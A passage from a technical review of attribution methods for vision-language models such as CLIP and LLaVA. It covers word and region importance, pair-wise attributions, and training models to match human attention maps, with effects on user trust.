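| Raw attention | 0.284 | 0.007 |
| Attention rollout | 0.122 | 0.105 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.108 | 0.115 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.100 | 0.129 |

Restoring the words with the most raw attention left CLIP almost unable to find the image, so raw attention is a very poor guide to word importance. Grad-ECLIP worked best on text when it combined the last eight layers and on images when it used only the last layer, so the same settings may not suit both word and image scores.

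Zhao and colleagues used Grad-ECLIP to calculate the average importance of each of the 1,000 most frequent words in a set of captions, then compared these scores with people's ratings of the words' concreteness, from 1 (most abstract) to 5 (most concrete). More concrete words tended to have higher importance scores in CLIP ($r^2 = 0.32$, a correlation of about 0.57). Much of this correlation may come from the difference between nouns and function words, since function words are both abstract and hard to see in a photo.

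Word frequency didn't seem to explain the result, because many common words had low importance and some rare, concrete ones had high importance. But CLIP's training captions aren't public, so Zhao and colleagues counted words in a collection of web text, where the frequencies may differ.

Zur and colleagues used integrated gradients and found a much weaker relationship. The scores for the original CLIP had a correlation of only 0.20 with concreteness and 0.16 with imageability (how easily a word brings a picture to mind). They scored tokens in 200 individual captions and descriptions, whereas Zhao and colleagues averaged each word's scores over many captions, which removes noise and usually raises a correlation. CLIP probably relies more on concrete words, but how much more is uncertain because the two studies also used different texts and methods.

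A word can be abstract and still be important to a person. In "left red thing", the abstract word "left" picks out the correct object when there are several red ones. Zhao and colleagues found that CLIP's heatmap for "left red thing" was nearly the same as its heatmap for "red". They also compared heatmaps with the correct objects in 50 computer-generated scenes. The average cosine similarity was 0.67 for colour words, 0.60 for shapes, 0.58 for materials, 0.46 for sizes and 0.28 for positions. Adding a position word to a shape, as in "left sphere", didn't change the similarity.

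*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) gives a reason to think that CLIP largely ignores position words, which heatmaps alone can't show. It tested how much of a caption's content could be recovered from the end marker, the only part of the text that CLIP compares with the image. For single-sentence captions, the marker kept 98% of the words' information about colour but only 52% of their information about spatial relations. The relation could still be recovered from its own tokens, so most of the loss happened between those tokens and the marker. Two larger CLIP models had the same problem. A low score for "left" is therefore probably faithful, even though people would consider the word essential.

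A word's position in the caption also matters. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* took the first two sentences of detailed captions and put up to five copies of "This is a photo." in front of them. CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2 all became worse at finding the right image, although the captions still contained the same information. The paper attributes this to a bias towards early tokens. The extra sentences may also have diluted the caption's features, and a control with the same sentences at the end would help separate the two effects.

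An early-token bias would favour the object that a caption mentions first. But the experiment moved whole sentences, so it doesn't show that CLIP gives more weight to the dog in "a dog and a ball" than in "a ball and a dog". Scoring both captions would test this. People would probably highlight the same two nouns in either order, so any change in CLIP's scores would be a disagreement with people caused by word order rather than meaning.

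## Why separate word and region scores hide which word goes with which region

If you asked people why "red" matters in the caption "a red car and a blue bus", most would point to the car. Neither a list of word scores nor a heatmap can record that answer, because the list covers only words and the heatmap covers only image regions. A model's word scores and region scores could both match people's perfectly even if the model connected "red" with the bus.

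### A red car and a blue bus

Suppose a photo shows a red car and a blue bus, and a contrastive model's matching score is the sum of contributions from word-region pairs. Two hypothetical models, A and B, have the following contributions.

| | A: car | A: bus | A: word total | B: car | B: bus | B: word total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "blue" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
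| Region total | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Models A and B have the same word scores, the same heatmap and the same matching score of 2, even though A connects each colour with the right vehicle and B connects each with the wrong one. A third model with 0.5 in every cell, which doesn't distinguish between the pairings, would also have the same scores and heatmap.

No calculation on the totals can tell these models apart, because adding any amount to the two cells on one diagonal of a two-by-two table and subtracting it from the other two leaves every total unchanged. In general, a table for $m$ words and $n$ regions has $mn$ entries, and the totals leave $(m-1)(n-1)$ of them free to vary. With 10 words and 196 patches, that is 1,755 of 1,960.

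Zhao and colleagues give a real example with the caption "A dog is playing with frisbee". The words "dog" and "frisbee" score highest, and the heatmap highlights the dog and the frisbee. The scores don't link each word to its object, though readers will naturally do so. Most human data also lacks this link. VQA-MHUG, for instance, records gaze on the question and on the photo, but not which word people had in mind when they looked at a region.

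One workaround is to give the model only the word "red" and draw a heatmap for that. That heatmap explains a different input, though, and the model may treat "red" differently when "car" follows it.

### Scoring pairs in contrastive models

A second-order attribution gives a score to each pair of inputs instead of each single input. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, start from the part of the matching score that needs both the image $a$ and the caption $b$:

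$$f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

The baselines are a black image $r_a$ and a row of padding tokens $r_b$. This has the same form as the interaction score that Hasić and colleagues use. In a contrastive model, $f(a,b) = g(a) \cdot h(b)$, where $g$ is the image encoder and $h$ the text encoder. Since neither encoder receives the other's input, the expression splits into one contribution for each patch $i$ and token $j$:

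$$A_{ij} = u_i \cdot w_j, \qquad u_i = \sum_{m \in i} (a_m - r_{a,m}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g\big(r_a + t(a - r_a)\big)}{\partial a_m}\, dt$$

Here $m$ runs over the numbers that describe patch $i$. The vector $u_i$ comes from applying integrated gradients to each of the image encoder's outputs, and $w_j$ is the equivalent for a text token. A pair's score is positive when the two vectors point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite directions. If the car has the vector (1, 0), the bus (0, 1), "red" (1, 0) and "blue" (0, 1), the result is model A. Swapping the two words' vectors gives model B.

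The scores add up to the expression above, apart from a small error from calculating the integral in 50 steps. They add up to the matching score itself only if the baselines match nothing, which is only approximately true. To find the regions that go with "red", a researcher draws that token's scores over the photo. To find the words that go with the car, the researcher adds up the scores of the car's patches for each token.

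Moeller and colleagues usually calculate the scores from the encoders' second-to-last layer, because starting from the raw input is much slower. By that layer, the token for "car" may already include information from "red", so the scores are not strictly tied to single words and patches.

The researchers tested the method on photos in which people had drawn boxes around objects named in the caption. They selected the word for one object and checked whether the word's highest-scoring patch was inside the object's box. For OpenAI's CLIP, the patch was inside the box in 79.0% of cases on COCO and 72.1% on Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photos. The best of four other pair-scoring methods reached 54.6% and 51.4%. Because each box belongs to a particular word, this test checks whether words are paired with the right regions, which a comparison with an ordinary human importance map can't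 do.

The result also depended on the model and the object. A version of CLIP trained on the public LAION dataset scored 63.3% on COCO. Further training on COCO's captions, without using any boxes, raised this to 83.2%. Before this further training, an average of 92% of the positive score for "sheep" fell inside the box, compared with only 7% for "snowboard".

The researchers looked at cases where less than 20% of the positive score was inside the box. About half came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields. In some of these cases, the attribution may be correct for a model that relies on context.

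Deletion tests give some evidence that the scores reflect the model's behavior. Removing the highest-scoring patches lowered CLIP's matching score faster than removing random ones (an area under the curve of 16.3 against 20.5). But the test kept the caption intact, so it measured how much a patch mattered for the whole caption, not for one word.

### Objects that do not match and wrong captions

Moeller and colleagues also used photos of two different objects named in the caption and scored each word against the boxes around both objects. The score for the correct object was positive in 97.1% of cases. The score for the other object was negative in 65.6%, or 70.1% after further training on COCO. So a mismatch often counts against the caption, but in roughly a third of cases a word got no penalty for the wrong object. They often saw positive scores for mismatched objects in scenes with familiar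 combinations, such as kitchens and streets.

They then replaced one object in a caption with a plausible but wrong one. In a hand-made set of 100 COCO examples, the matching score fell in 95.2% of cases, and so did the pair score between the replaced word and the original object's box. In an automatically generated set, the matching score fell in 89.1% of cases but the pair score in only 74.1%. So in at least 15% of the automatically generated cases, the matching score fell but the pair score didn't. The drop in those cases must have come from other pairs or from the method's approximations.

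These tests replace nouns, so they show that CLIP can connect "car" with a car, but not that it connects "red" with the car and "blue" with the bus. A stricter test would compare the correct caption with "a blue car and a red bus", which contains the same words. In the invented example, this swap would lower model A's score and raise model B's, while the score of the model with 0.5 in every cell would stay the same. CLIP responds weakly to position words, so it may not pass this test.

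### Weighted Banzhaf interactions

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, find pair scores without using gradients. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random sets of patches and tokens and records the matching score each time. It then looks for the scores $e$ that best predict these results for every set $M$ of visible parts:

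$$\hat{f}(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

A pair can be a word and a patch, two words, or two patches. Weighted Banzhaf interactions, unlike Shapley interactions, keep each word or patch visible with probability $p$, independently of the others. A high $p$ keeps most of the photo and caption intact, so the inputs are closer to the model's training data.

Pair scores can always be turned back into single scores:

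$$\text{score of } i = e_i + p\sum_{j \neq i} e_{ij}$$

This sum removes the information about which word goes with which region. If only the pairs matter and $p = 0.5$, "red" gets a score of 0.5 in both model A and model B.

In one photo, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" in the caption and a patch containing the printed word "dollar". High scores for "doll" and for a patch elsewhere in the photo would not have revealed this mistake.

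Baniecki and colleagues tested several methods on grids of four images with captions that named one to four of the objects. They scored each method by the share of total interaction strength that had the right sign, meaning positive between a word and the object it names and negative between a word and the other images.

| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
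| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values for single parts | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, $p = 0.5$ | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The scores in the first two rows decline largely because the format uses the same heatmap for every word. If that heatmap marks all $k$ named objects equally, only $1/k$ of it can be in the right place for any one word. Grad-ECLIP's scores for two to four objects are close to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so they are weak evidence of how well it finds the important regions overall.

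Moeller and colleagues' method did best on grids with two or more objects, but FIxLIP did better on deletion and insertion tests. Baniecki and colleagues think the older method did worse on these tests because it leaves out the effects of single parts and of pairs within the photo or within the caption. FIxLIP also has an advantage on these tests because they use masked inputs, and it fits its scores to the model's responses to masked inputs. A good score on the grids shows that a method connects words with the objects people would choose, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

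This approach takes far more computation than single-score methods, which need about a second per input, because there are so many pairs. With 196 patches and 30 text tokens, there are 25,425 pairs, or 5,880 counting only those between a patch and a word. FIxLIP reduces the computation by encoding masked photos and masked captions separately and then combining them, so 1,000 of each require 2,000 encoder runs but give a million matching scores. This made the model's part of the calculation more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about 5 times faster. The main experiments still used about two million matching scores per explanation, and the whole study took about 16 days on a cluster with 16 A100 GPUs.

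Pair scores also depend on the choice of units. In *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026) applied FIxLIP to a medical model that splits "saddle embolus" (a type of blood clot) into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". Hiding "sad" while "dle" stays visible leaves meaningless text, so they used a grammar parser to group related words and hid each group as a whole. On captions of fewer than 10 words, grouping raised the gap between the insertion and deletion curves from 0.73 to 0.79 (higher is better), a small gain compared with the variation between captions. On captions of more than 30 words, the ungrouped version did slightly better.

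Rymarski and colleagues suggest that the ungrouped version may have reflected the model's scattered attention to background noise and adverbs. If the model does respond to these, the messier explanation is more faithful. Grouping can also remove information a researcher wants. When "red car" is scored as a single unit, the score can't show whether the model matched "red" itself to the car or the bus.

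### What a text share or image share measures

Some researchers ask a broader question, namely how much of the output came from the text and how much from the image. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, estimate a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for every patch and text token, remove the signs and add the values up:

$$\text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|}$$

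The image share is the remainder. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so it also works when the model is wrong. Earlier studies compared a model's accuracy with and without the image, which can't show when a model used the image but misinterpreted it.

On a benchmark that pairs photos with correct and slightly altered captions, the average text share was 50.7% for CLIP and 41.9% for LXMERT, an older model that mixes text and image inside its layers. For four versions of ALBEF, a similar model, it was between 56% and 62%. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that models differ in which kind of input they favour, contrary to what previous studies had suggested.

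CLIP's even split may reflect the formula more than the model. If a matching score consists only of word-region pairs, Shapley values give half of each pair's contribution to the word and half to the region. The word and region totals are then equal no matter which words the model pairs with which regions, unless positive and negative contributions cancel differently for words than for regions. Models A and B, for example, both have a text share of exactly 50%.

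A share also doesn't show whether the model used the right regions. When Parcalabescu and Frank moved from captions with small numbers to a harder counting test, LXMERT's accuracy at choosing the correct caption fell from 69.2% to 42.6%, while its text share barely changed, from 47.3% to 46.4%. In another example, LXMERT correctly gave a high matching score to a caption for a photo of a thumb and a phone. But some of the regions that contributed to that score did not make sense, and the model had not connected the word "phone" with the phone in the photo.

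Removing the signs also hides whether a word raised or lowered the matching score. When the caption wrongly mentioned a keyboard, that word lowered the score in ALBEF, as it should, but raised it in CLIP and LXMERT. Both effects count as use of the text in a text share.

*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) extended the method to generative models. It calculated Shapley values for every answer token, rescaled them so that their absolute values added up to 1, and averaged them over the answer. When four models answered questions about photos, text accounted for 85% to 97% of the total. Its share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower when the models explained their answers, so the image contributed more to the explanations than to the answers.

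The text includes the instructions and the question, without which the model has no reason to produce that answer, so the image's 3% to 15% share doesn't measure how much these models need the image. The averaging can also hide some effects, because a patch that supports one answer token and opposes another by the same amount scores zero.

Attention is an even less reliable measure of how much the text and the image each contribute. *When Language Overrules* (2025) sorted questions into five groups by how strongly LLaVA-1.5's attention favoured text over the image. Adding the image lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points in the group where attention favoured text least, and raised it by 20 points in the group where attention favoured text most. The image therefore helped most where the model appeared, from its attention, to be neglecting it.

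Shares help researchers rank patches and words in one list. Yuan and colleagues multiply all image scores by a single factor so the totals match each input's estimated share. When a model correctly counted two dogs, two older methods had no image patches among their ten highest-ranked tokens, while theirs had seven. Because every patch gets the same factor, the patches stay in the same order relative to each other, and the list still doesn't show which word goes with which patch.

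### Generative models

Pair scores are easiest to extend to question-answering models that choose from a fixed list of answers. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) calculates an interaction score for each patch-word pair, averaging over random selections of the other patches and words. With 49 patches, this took 17.5 to 70 seconds per example on a laptop, depending on the number of selections.

One model was asked "What color is the top of the bottle?" and answered "orange" instead of "white". The question had strong positive interactions with colourful objects lower in the refrigerator, which would explain the mistake. However, the paper describes the output being explained as both the predicted answer and the correct answer. These differ when the model is wrong, so it isn't certain that the objects supported "orange". Negative scores are also ambiguous, because they can indicate either conflict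 or redundancy between a word and a region.

In a generative model, the photo and the question pass through the same layers, so the expression that Moeller and colleagues split into pairs no longer separates, and FIxLIP can't reuse separately encoded photos and captions. *DEX-AR* (2026) notes that earlier answer tokens are inputs too, so there are many more combinations to score. With 256 visual tokens, 10 question tokens and 20 answer tokens, there are 51,200 combinations of a visual token, a question token and an answer token. Replacing the question token with an earlier answer token adds another 48,640.

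A simpler option is to make one heatmap for each word of the answer. Chen and colleagues do this by applying their search to one word at a time and holding the preceding words fixed. If a model writes "a red car", separate heatmaps for "red" and "car" can show whether both words came from the same vehicle. This doesn't work for words in the question. If the user asks "Is the red car parked?" and the model answers "yes", the single heatmap doesn't show where the model located "red". The search is also slow. For captions from LLaVA-1.5, it took 258 seconds per photo, compared with 36 for the adapted iGOS++, though it needed a third of the memory.

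Heatmaps for different answer words can also contaminate each other. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, show a caption in which the model writes "plate" before "fork". The heatmap for "fork" then also marks the plate. Their correction subtracts the heatmaps of earlier tokens, weighted by how closely each one relates to the current word:

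$$\bar{A}_t = \max\!\left(0,\; A_t - s\,\frac{\sum_{k<t} r_{tk} A_k}{\sum_{k<t} r_{tk}}\right)$$

Here $A_t$ is the heatmap for token $t$, $r_{tk}$ is the relation between $t$ and the earlier token $k$, and $s$ scales the subtracted map to fit $A_t$ as closely as possible. The full method also filters out isolated bright patches.

The corrected heatmaps overlap better with object outlines, but they aren't necessarily more faithful. Forks often lie next to plates, so the plate may have made "fork" more probable, and the subtraction would then remove evidence that the model used. Li and colleagues measured plausibility because altering the photo can change the generated text, which makes the results hard to compare. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the original answer fixed.

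A drawback of holding the earlier words fixed is that it removes any influence that passes through them. If the plate in the photo led the model to write "plate", and that word then made "fork" more likely, Chen and colleagues' heatmap for "fork" would leave out this influence, while Yuan and colleagues' method would count it. Chen and colleagues measure what the photo adds once "plate" has been written, and Yuan and colleagues measure the photo's overall contribution to "fork". A person who marks the fork as the evidence for "fork" hasn't chosen between these two measures, so comparing the heatmaps with that person's map can't show which one is right.

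## What happens when models are trained to match human maps

If human-like attributions are a sign of human-like reliance, then training a model to produce human-like heatmaps should also change what the model relies on. Researchers can also use such training to test whether more human-like attention causes better answers, which the correlation between gaze and accuracy in VQA-MHUG could not establish.

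Many of these studies use VQA-CP, a rearranged question-answering dataset in which the most common answers differ between the training and test sets. For questions beginning "What sport", the most common answer might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in testing. A model that answers from the words "What sport" alone does badly on the test set, so researchers have often taken high accuracy on VQA-CP as a sign that a model uses the photo.

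### Training on attention, gradients and predicted gaze

Qiao, Dong and Xu (2017), in *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering*, penalised a model when its attention map differed from a human one. VQA-HAT covers only about a tenth of the questions in its parent dataset, so they first trained a separate network on it to predict human maps for the rest. They then trained the question-answering model with the loss

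$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \sum_i (m_i - h_i)^2$$

where $L_{\text{answer}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers, $m_i$ and $h_i$ are the values of the model's map and the predicted human map in cell $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the maps count. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 61.84% to 61.99%.

The model selects image features with two attention maps, and a small extra network combines these into the map $m$, so $m$ is not exactly the attention that the model uses. The extra network could learn to produce a human-like map from attention that isn't human-like. The map-predicting network has the same component, and replacing it with a plain average lowered the rank correlation with people's maps from 0.668 to 0.411.

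Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, trained gradients instead. Their base model, UpDn, receives a photo as a set of detected regions. The importance $\alpha_r$ of region $r$ is the gradient of the correct answer's score $o$, summed over the region's features $P^r_i$. The loss adds up the differences for all pairs of regions that the model and people rank in opposite orders:

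$$L = \sum_{(r',\,r)\,\in\,\text{misranked pairs}} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda L_{\text{answer}}, \qquad \alpha_r = \sum_i \frac{\partial o}{\partial P^r_i}$$

If people rank the racket above the net, but the model's gradients are 0.1 for the racket and 0.4 for the net, the pair adds 0.3 to the loss. Training can reduce this loss by changing any layer, including those after the attention weights.

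| Training | Accuracy on VQA-CP | Accuracy on ordinary questions (VQA v2) |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 39.49% | 62.85% |
| With attention weights matched to people | 39.37% | 63.24% |
| With gradients matched to people (HINT) | 46.73% | 63.38% |

HINT used human maps for only 6% of the training data. It raised the rank correlation between the model's importance scores and human maps from −0.09 to 0.18. To explain why attention training had failed on VQA-CP, Selvaraju and colleagues hid one region at a time and measured how much the answer's score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights, so a model could learn human-like attention without using it in later layers.

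MULAN, from Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Integration of Human-Like Attention in Visual Question Answering*, has no map loss. It feeds predicted human attention into the model. One predictor scores the words of the question, and another predicts where people look in a photo during three seconds of viewing. The score $a_i$ of token $i$ enters the attention formula as

$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{a_i\, q_i K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

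As written, a high $a_i$ concentrates token $i$'s attention on fewer tokens. It doesn't make other tokens attend more to token $i$, though one might expect "human attention" to have that effect.

Accuracy rose from 73.65% to 73.98% with both the word and image predictors, compared with 73.77% for the word predictor alone and 73.67% for the image predictor alone. The result depended on where the scores entered the model. Moving the word scores from the first layer to the second lowered accuracy to 73.64%. Sood and colleagues compared seven placements on the same test questions, so part of the gain may come from picking the best one.

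### Random maps work as well

The strongest evidence against these methods comes from Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan's *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (2020). They trained UpDn with HINT and with SCR, a related method that penalises the model when an unimportant region has a larger gradient than an important one. They then repeated the training with random maps and with inverted maps, which mark everything the human evidence leaves out.

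| Maps used in training | VQA-CP accuracy with HINT | VQA-CP accuracy with SCR | Rank correlation with human maps (HINT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% | 0.011 |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 0.102 |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% | −0.005 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 0.051 |
| Random, new in every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% | 0.057 |

Training on human maps made the model's attributions somewhat more human-like, but its accuracy improved just as much without this change. The HINT model trained on human maps and each version trained on other maps were either both right or both wrong on about 90% to 92% of questions.

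Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning that the additional loss keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely. HINT lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0% to 73.9%. In VQA-CP, "no" is more common than "yes" in training but less common in the test, so a model can score higher on the test by answering "no" less often. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with human maps and to 67.2% with inverted maps. On questions that were neither yes-or-no nor about numbers, HINT with human maps raised accuracy only from 47.2% to 47.5%.

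To test this explanation, they replaced the map loss with one that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. The model reached 48.9% when they applied this loss, which uses no maps, to just 1% of the training data.

For 70% of the correct answers from the HINT model trained on human maps, the region with the highest importance score (the largest gradient) was still not among the three that people considered most relevant. For example, when asked "Is the sport being played tennis or volleyball?", versions trained on human, inverted and random maps all correctly answered "tennis", but none had its largest gradient on a relevant region.

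### When correct maps help

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, agreed that a random-map control was needed and designed a method that passes it. Besides matching gradients to the reference map, VisFIS trains the model to answer correctly when only the important regions are visible, to give uncertain predictions when only unimportant regions are visible, and to have small gradients on unimportant regions. The table gives UpDn's accuracy on questions whose answers are distributed differently from the training answers.

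| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Answers, with random regions hidden | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random maps | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

Only the VQA-HAT maps come from people marking evidence. For CLEVR-XAI (computer-generated scenes) and GQA (photos), the relevant objects come from the data used to generate the questions.

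Random maps may be an unfairly weak baseline, because VisFIS then trains the model to give the right answer from the same arbitrary regions every time, which could teach it to guess. Hiding different random regions each time is a fairer comparison. VisFIS with human maps still beats it on all three datasets, so the human maps helped beyond the effect of regularisation alone.

That contribution came mostly from altering the input. Ying and colleagues tested VisFIS on CLEVR-XAI, giving random maps to one part of the method at a time. Accuracy fell from 43.8% to 36.7% when the random maps determined which regions stayed visible, and to 39.6% when they were the target for the gradients. Using random maps in the part that shrinks gradients on unimportant regions did not lower accuracy (44.2%).

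The full method also made attributions less similar to the reference maps, lowering their rank correlation from 0.288 to 0.227, although accuracy rose by 7 percentage points. Matching gradients alone raised the correlation to 0.372 but raised accuracy only to 41.6%. A researcher who judged these models by their agreement with the maps would have ranked the best one below the untreated one.

In CLEVR-XAI, agreement between an attribution and the reference map predicted whether an individual answer was correct only when the attribution was faithful. Among the attributions that did best on faithfulness tests, about 90% of answers were correct when agreement was highest and about 12.5% when it was lowest. Among unfaithful attributions, agreement had almost no relationship with accuracy. Like the VQA-MHUG results, these are only correlations.

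Another reason for HINT's poor results may be that the evidence was often missing from the model's input. UpDn receives the output of an object detector. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that all the relevant objects were present and correctly identified for only 30% of their GQA training questions. If the detector mistakes a cow for another object, a map that marks the cow's position trains the model to answer "cow" from input that describes the other object.

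Reich and Schultz corrected the relevant objects in the training inputs but tested the models on ordinary detector output. The test questions had a shifted distribution of answers, and their relevant objects were all present in the input. The table shows how much each method changed accuracy compared with training on the same inputs without maps.

| Method | Uncorrected training inputs | Corrected training inputs |
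|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | +1.7 points | +6.3 points |
| Matching attention weights | −0.7 | +3.6 |
| SCR | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| HINT | −1.1 | +1.6 |

Matching attention weights, which had failed in earlier studies, now helped more than matching gradients with HINT. More accurate maps also helped more. The gain from VisFIS was only 3.9 points when relevant objects were identified by position rather than content. General regularisation wouldn't obviously produce that difference, but training with random maps on the corrected inputs would be a stronger test.

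The benefit did not carry over consistently to VQA-HAT, where some methods made the model rely more on the relevant objects without making it more accurate. Reich and Schultz could not determine why. The available labels covered only 80 object types, and answering VQA-HAT's questions often requires common sense as well as finding a named object.

### Rewarding human-like heatmaps

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, brought the idea to generative models that reason in writing before they answer. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL on 272,881 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on 8,080 questions with boxes around the relevant part of the image. For each question, the model wrote eight responses. Each response received 1 point for a correct answer, 1 point for the right format and up to 1 point for the share of its heatmap $s$ inside the box:

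$$R_{\text{box}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{box}} s_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{image}} s_i}$$

Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. If two correct, well-formatted responses have 20% and 40% of their heatmaps inside the box, they receive 2.2 and 2.4 points, so training favours the second.

Training requires a heatmap for every response, so each one must take little computation. For each image patch, the method adds up the patch's direct contributions to the scores of the answer's tokens, weighted by the attention that passes through the written reasoning, and drops negative contributions. It leaves out any influence the patch has through other patches or the question.

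The table shows accuracy on five of the ten benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Original model | After worked examples | After Saliency-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 86.7% | 87.6% | 88.1% |
| ChartQA | 84.0% | 87.2% | 88.2% |
| MMStar | 62.4% | 60.1% | 62.6% |
| MMBench | 82.8% | 78.8% | 81.8% |
| SalBench | 49.1% | 57.1% | 63.7% |

Compared with using all three rewards, average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 1.5% lower without the box reward and 0.6% lower with only the box reward. Rewarding only the heatmap therefore worked better than rewarding correct answers and format. The boxes may have taught the model to use the right evidence, but Shrestha and colleagues' results are a reason to test that explanation by repeating the training with boxes from other images.

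Training with the box reward raised the share of the heatmap inside the box from the original model's 19.3% to 30.1%. Training without that reward raised it to 25.3%, so more than half of the increase did not require rewarding agreement.

Gong and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests on the original 3-billion-parameter model. On photos from COCO, removing the top 5% of pixels lowered the normalised likelihood of the response to 71.0%, compared with 76.4% for the next-best method. Restoring the top 15% raised it to 14.4%, compared with 23.5% for the best method. The heatmap was a reasonable guide to the model before training. It may be a worse guide afterwards, because training rewarded the model for making this heatmap look right. Repeating the tests on the trained model, with other attribution methods as well, would show whether it is.

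### Matching the map without using the region

A model can satisfy these losses while hardly using the photo. Suppose its score for "tennis" is

$$f = 5 + 0.02\,r + 0.01\,c$$

where the 5 comes from the words "What sport", and $r$ and $c$ are 1 when the racket and the court lines are visible and 0 when they are hidden. People marked the racket. The model's gradients rank the racket above the lines, so HINT's ranking loss is zero. If the heatmap shows these contributions, two thirds of it lies on the racket. Yet hiding both regions lowers the score only from 5.03 to 5, and the model would probably answer "tennis" for a photo of volleyball too.

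The losses miss this because they compare regions only with one another. Dividing every region's influence by 100 would not change the ranking or the share inside the box. An attention map that always adds up to 1 has the same limitation.

High accuracy on questions with shifted answers doesn't rule out such a model either. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), Reich and Schultz checked whether UpDn's answers depended on the relevant objects. On a shifted version of GQA, UpDn answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, but it both answered correctly and made good use of the relevant objects on only 14.9%.

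They therefore built a test in which the relevant object changes. The question stays the same, but a cat in the model's input becomes a dog, for example, so the correct answer changes. Four trained models scored 40% to 43% on the original inputs and only 14% to 21% on the altered ones. After training on corrected inputs, without any map loss, they scored 59% to 64% on the altered inputs. Their accuracy on the original inputs rose by less than 2 percentage points, so an ordinary test would have barely shown the change in what they relied on.

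The swap was easy because these models received each object as a description of its name, attributes and position. With a real photo, a researcher would need an image editor, as in the chest X-ray tests.

Combining this test with mismatched maps would separate the possible effects of map training. A researcher could train one copy of a model on the correct human maps, a second on human maps from other photos, and a third on answers alone. As in deletion and insertion tests, maps from other photos are a fairer control than random numbers. The researcher would then replace the tennis scene in a photo with volleyball. If the first copy changes its answer to "volleyball" more often than the other two, the correct maps changed what it relies on. If the first two do equally well and both beat the third, the benefit came from the extra training. If the first copy's heatmap highlights the ball but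 its answer is still "tennis", the training changed the heatmap without making the model use what it highlights.

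## How agreement and disagreement affect trust

When users judge whether a heatmap highlights a sensible region, they are comparing it with their own view of which regions matter. If the region makes sense, they tend to expect the model's answer to be right. In several experiments this was a poor guide to accuracy, because the heatmaps looked almost as sensible when the model was wrong as when it was right. Training a model to produce human-like heatmaps could make this worse, since the heatmaps may become more convincing without the answers becoming more accurate.

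### Stated trust, following and good judgment

"Trust" can mean how much users say they trust a model, how often they follow it, or whether they follow it when it is right and not when it is wrong. For example, if a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, two users could each accept 70 of its answers, but one might accept more wrong answers than the other.

| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Correct judgments (of 100) |
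|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 49 | 21 | 58 |
| Second user | 65 | 5 | 90 |

Both users follow the model equally often, and they might give it the same rating in a survey. But the first user might as well have accepted answers at random. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, use the term over-reliance for believing a wrong answer and under-reliance for disbelieving a right one. (This is a person's reliance on the model, not the model's reliance on parts of its input.)

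Ratings of trust can't show whether people accept wrong classifications or reject correct ones. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated how far they agreed with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." Whether a high or low rating is appropriate depends on whether the classification is right. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists complained that heatmaps for a muscle disease were too broad and often in the wrong place. Five of them fully distrusted the model and the other two leaned towards distrust, but these ratings don't show how often they would have rejected a correct diagnosis.

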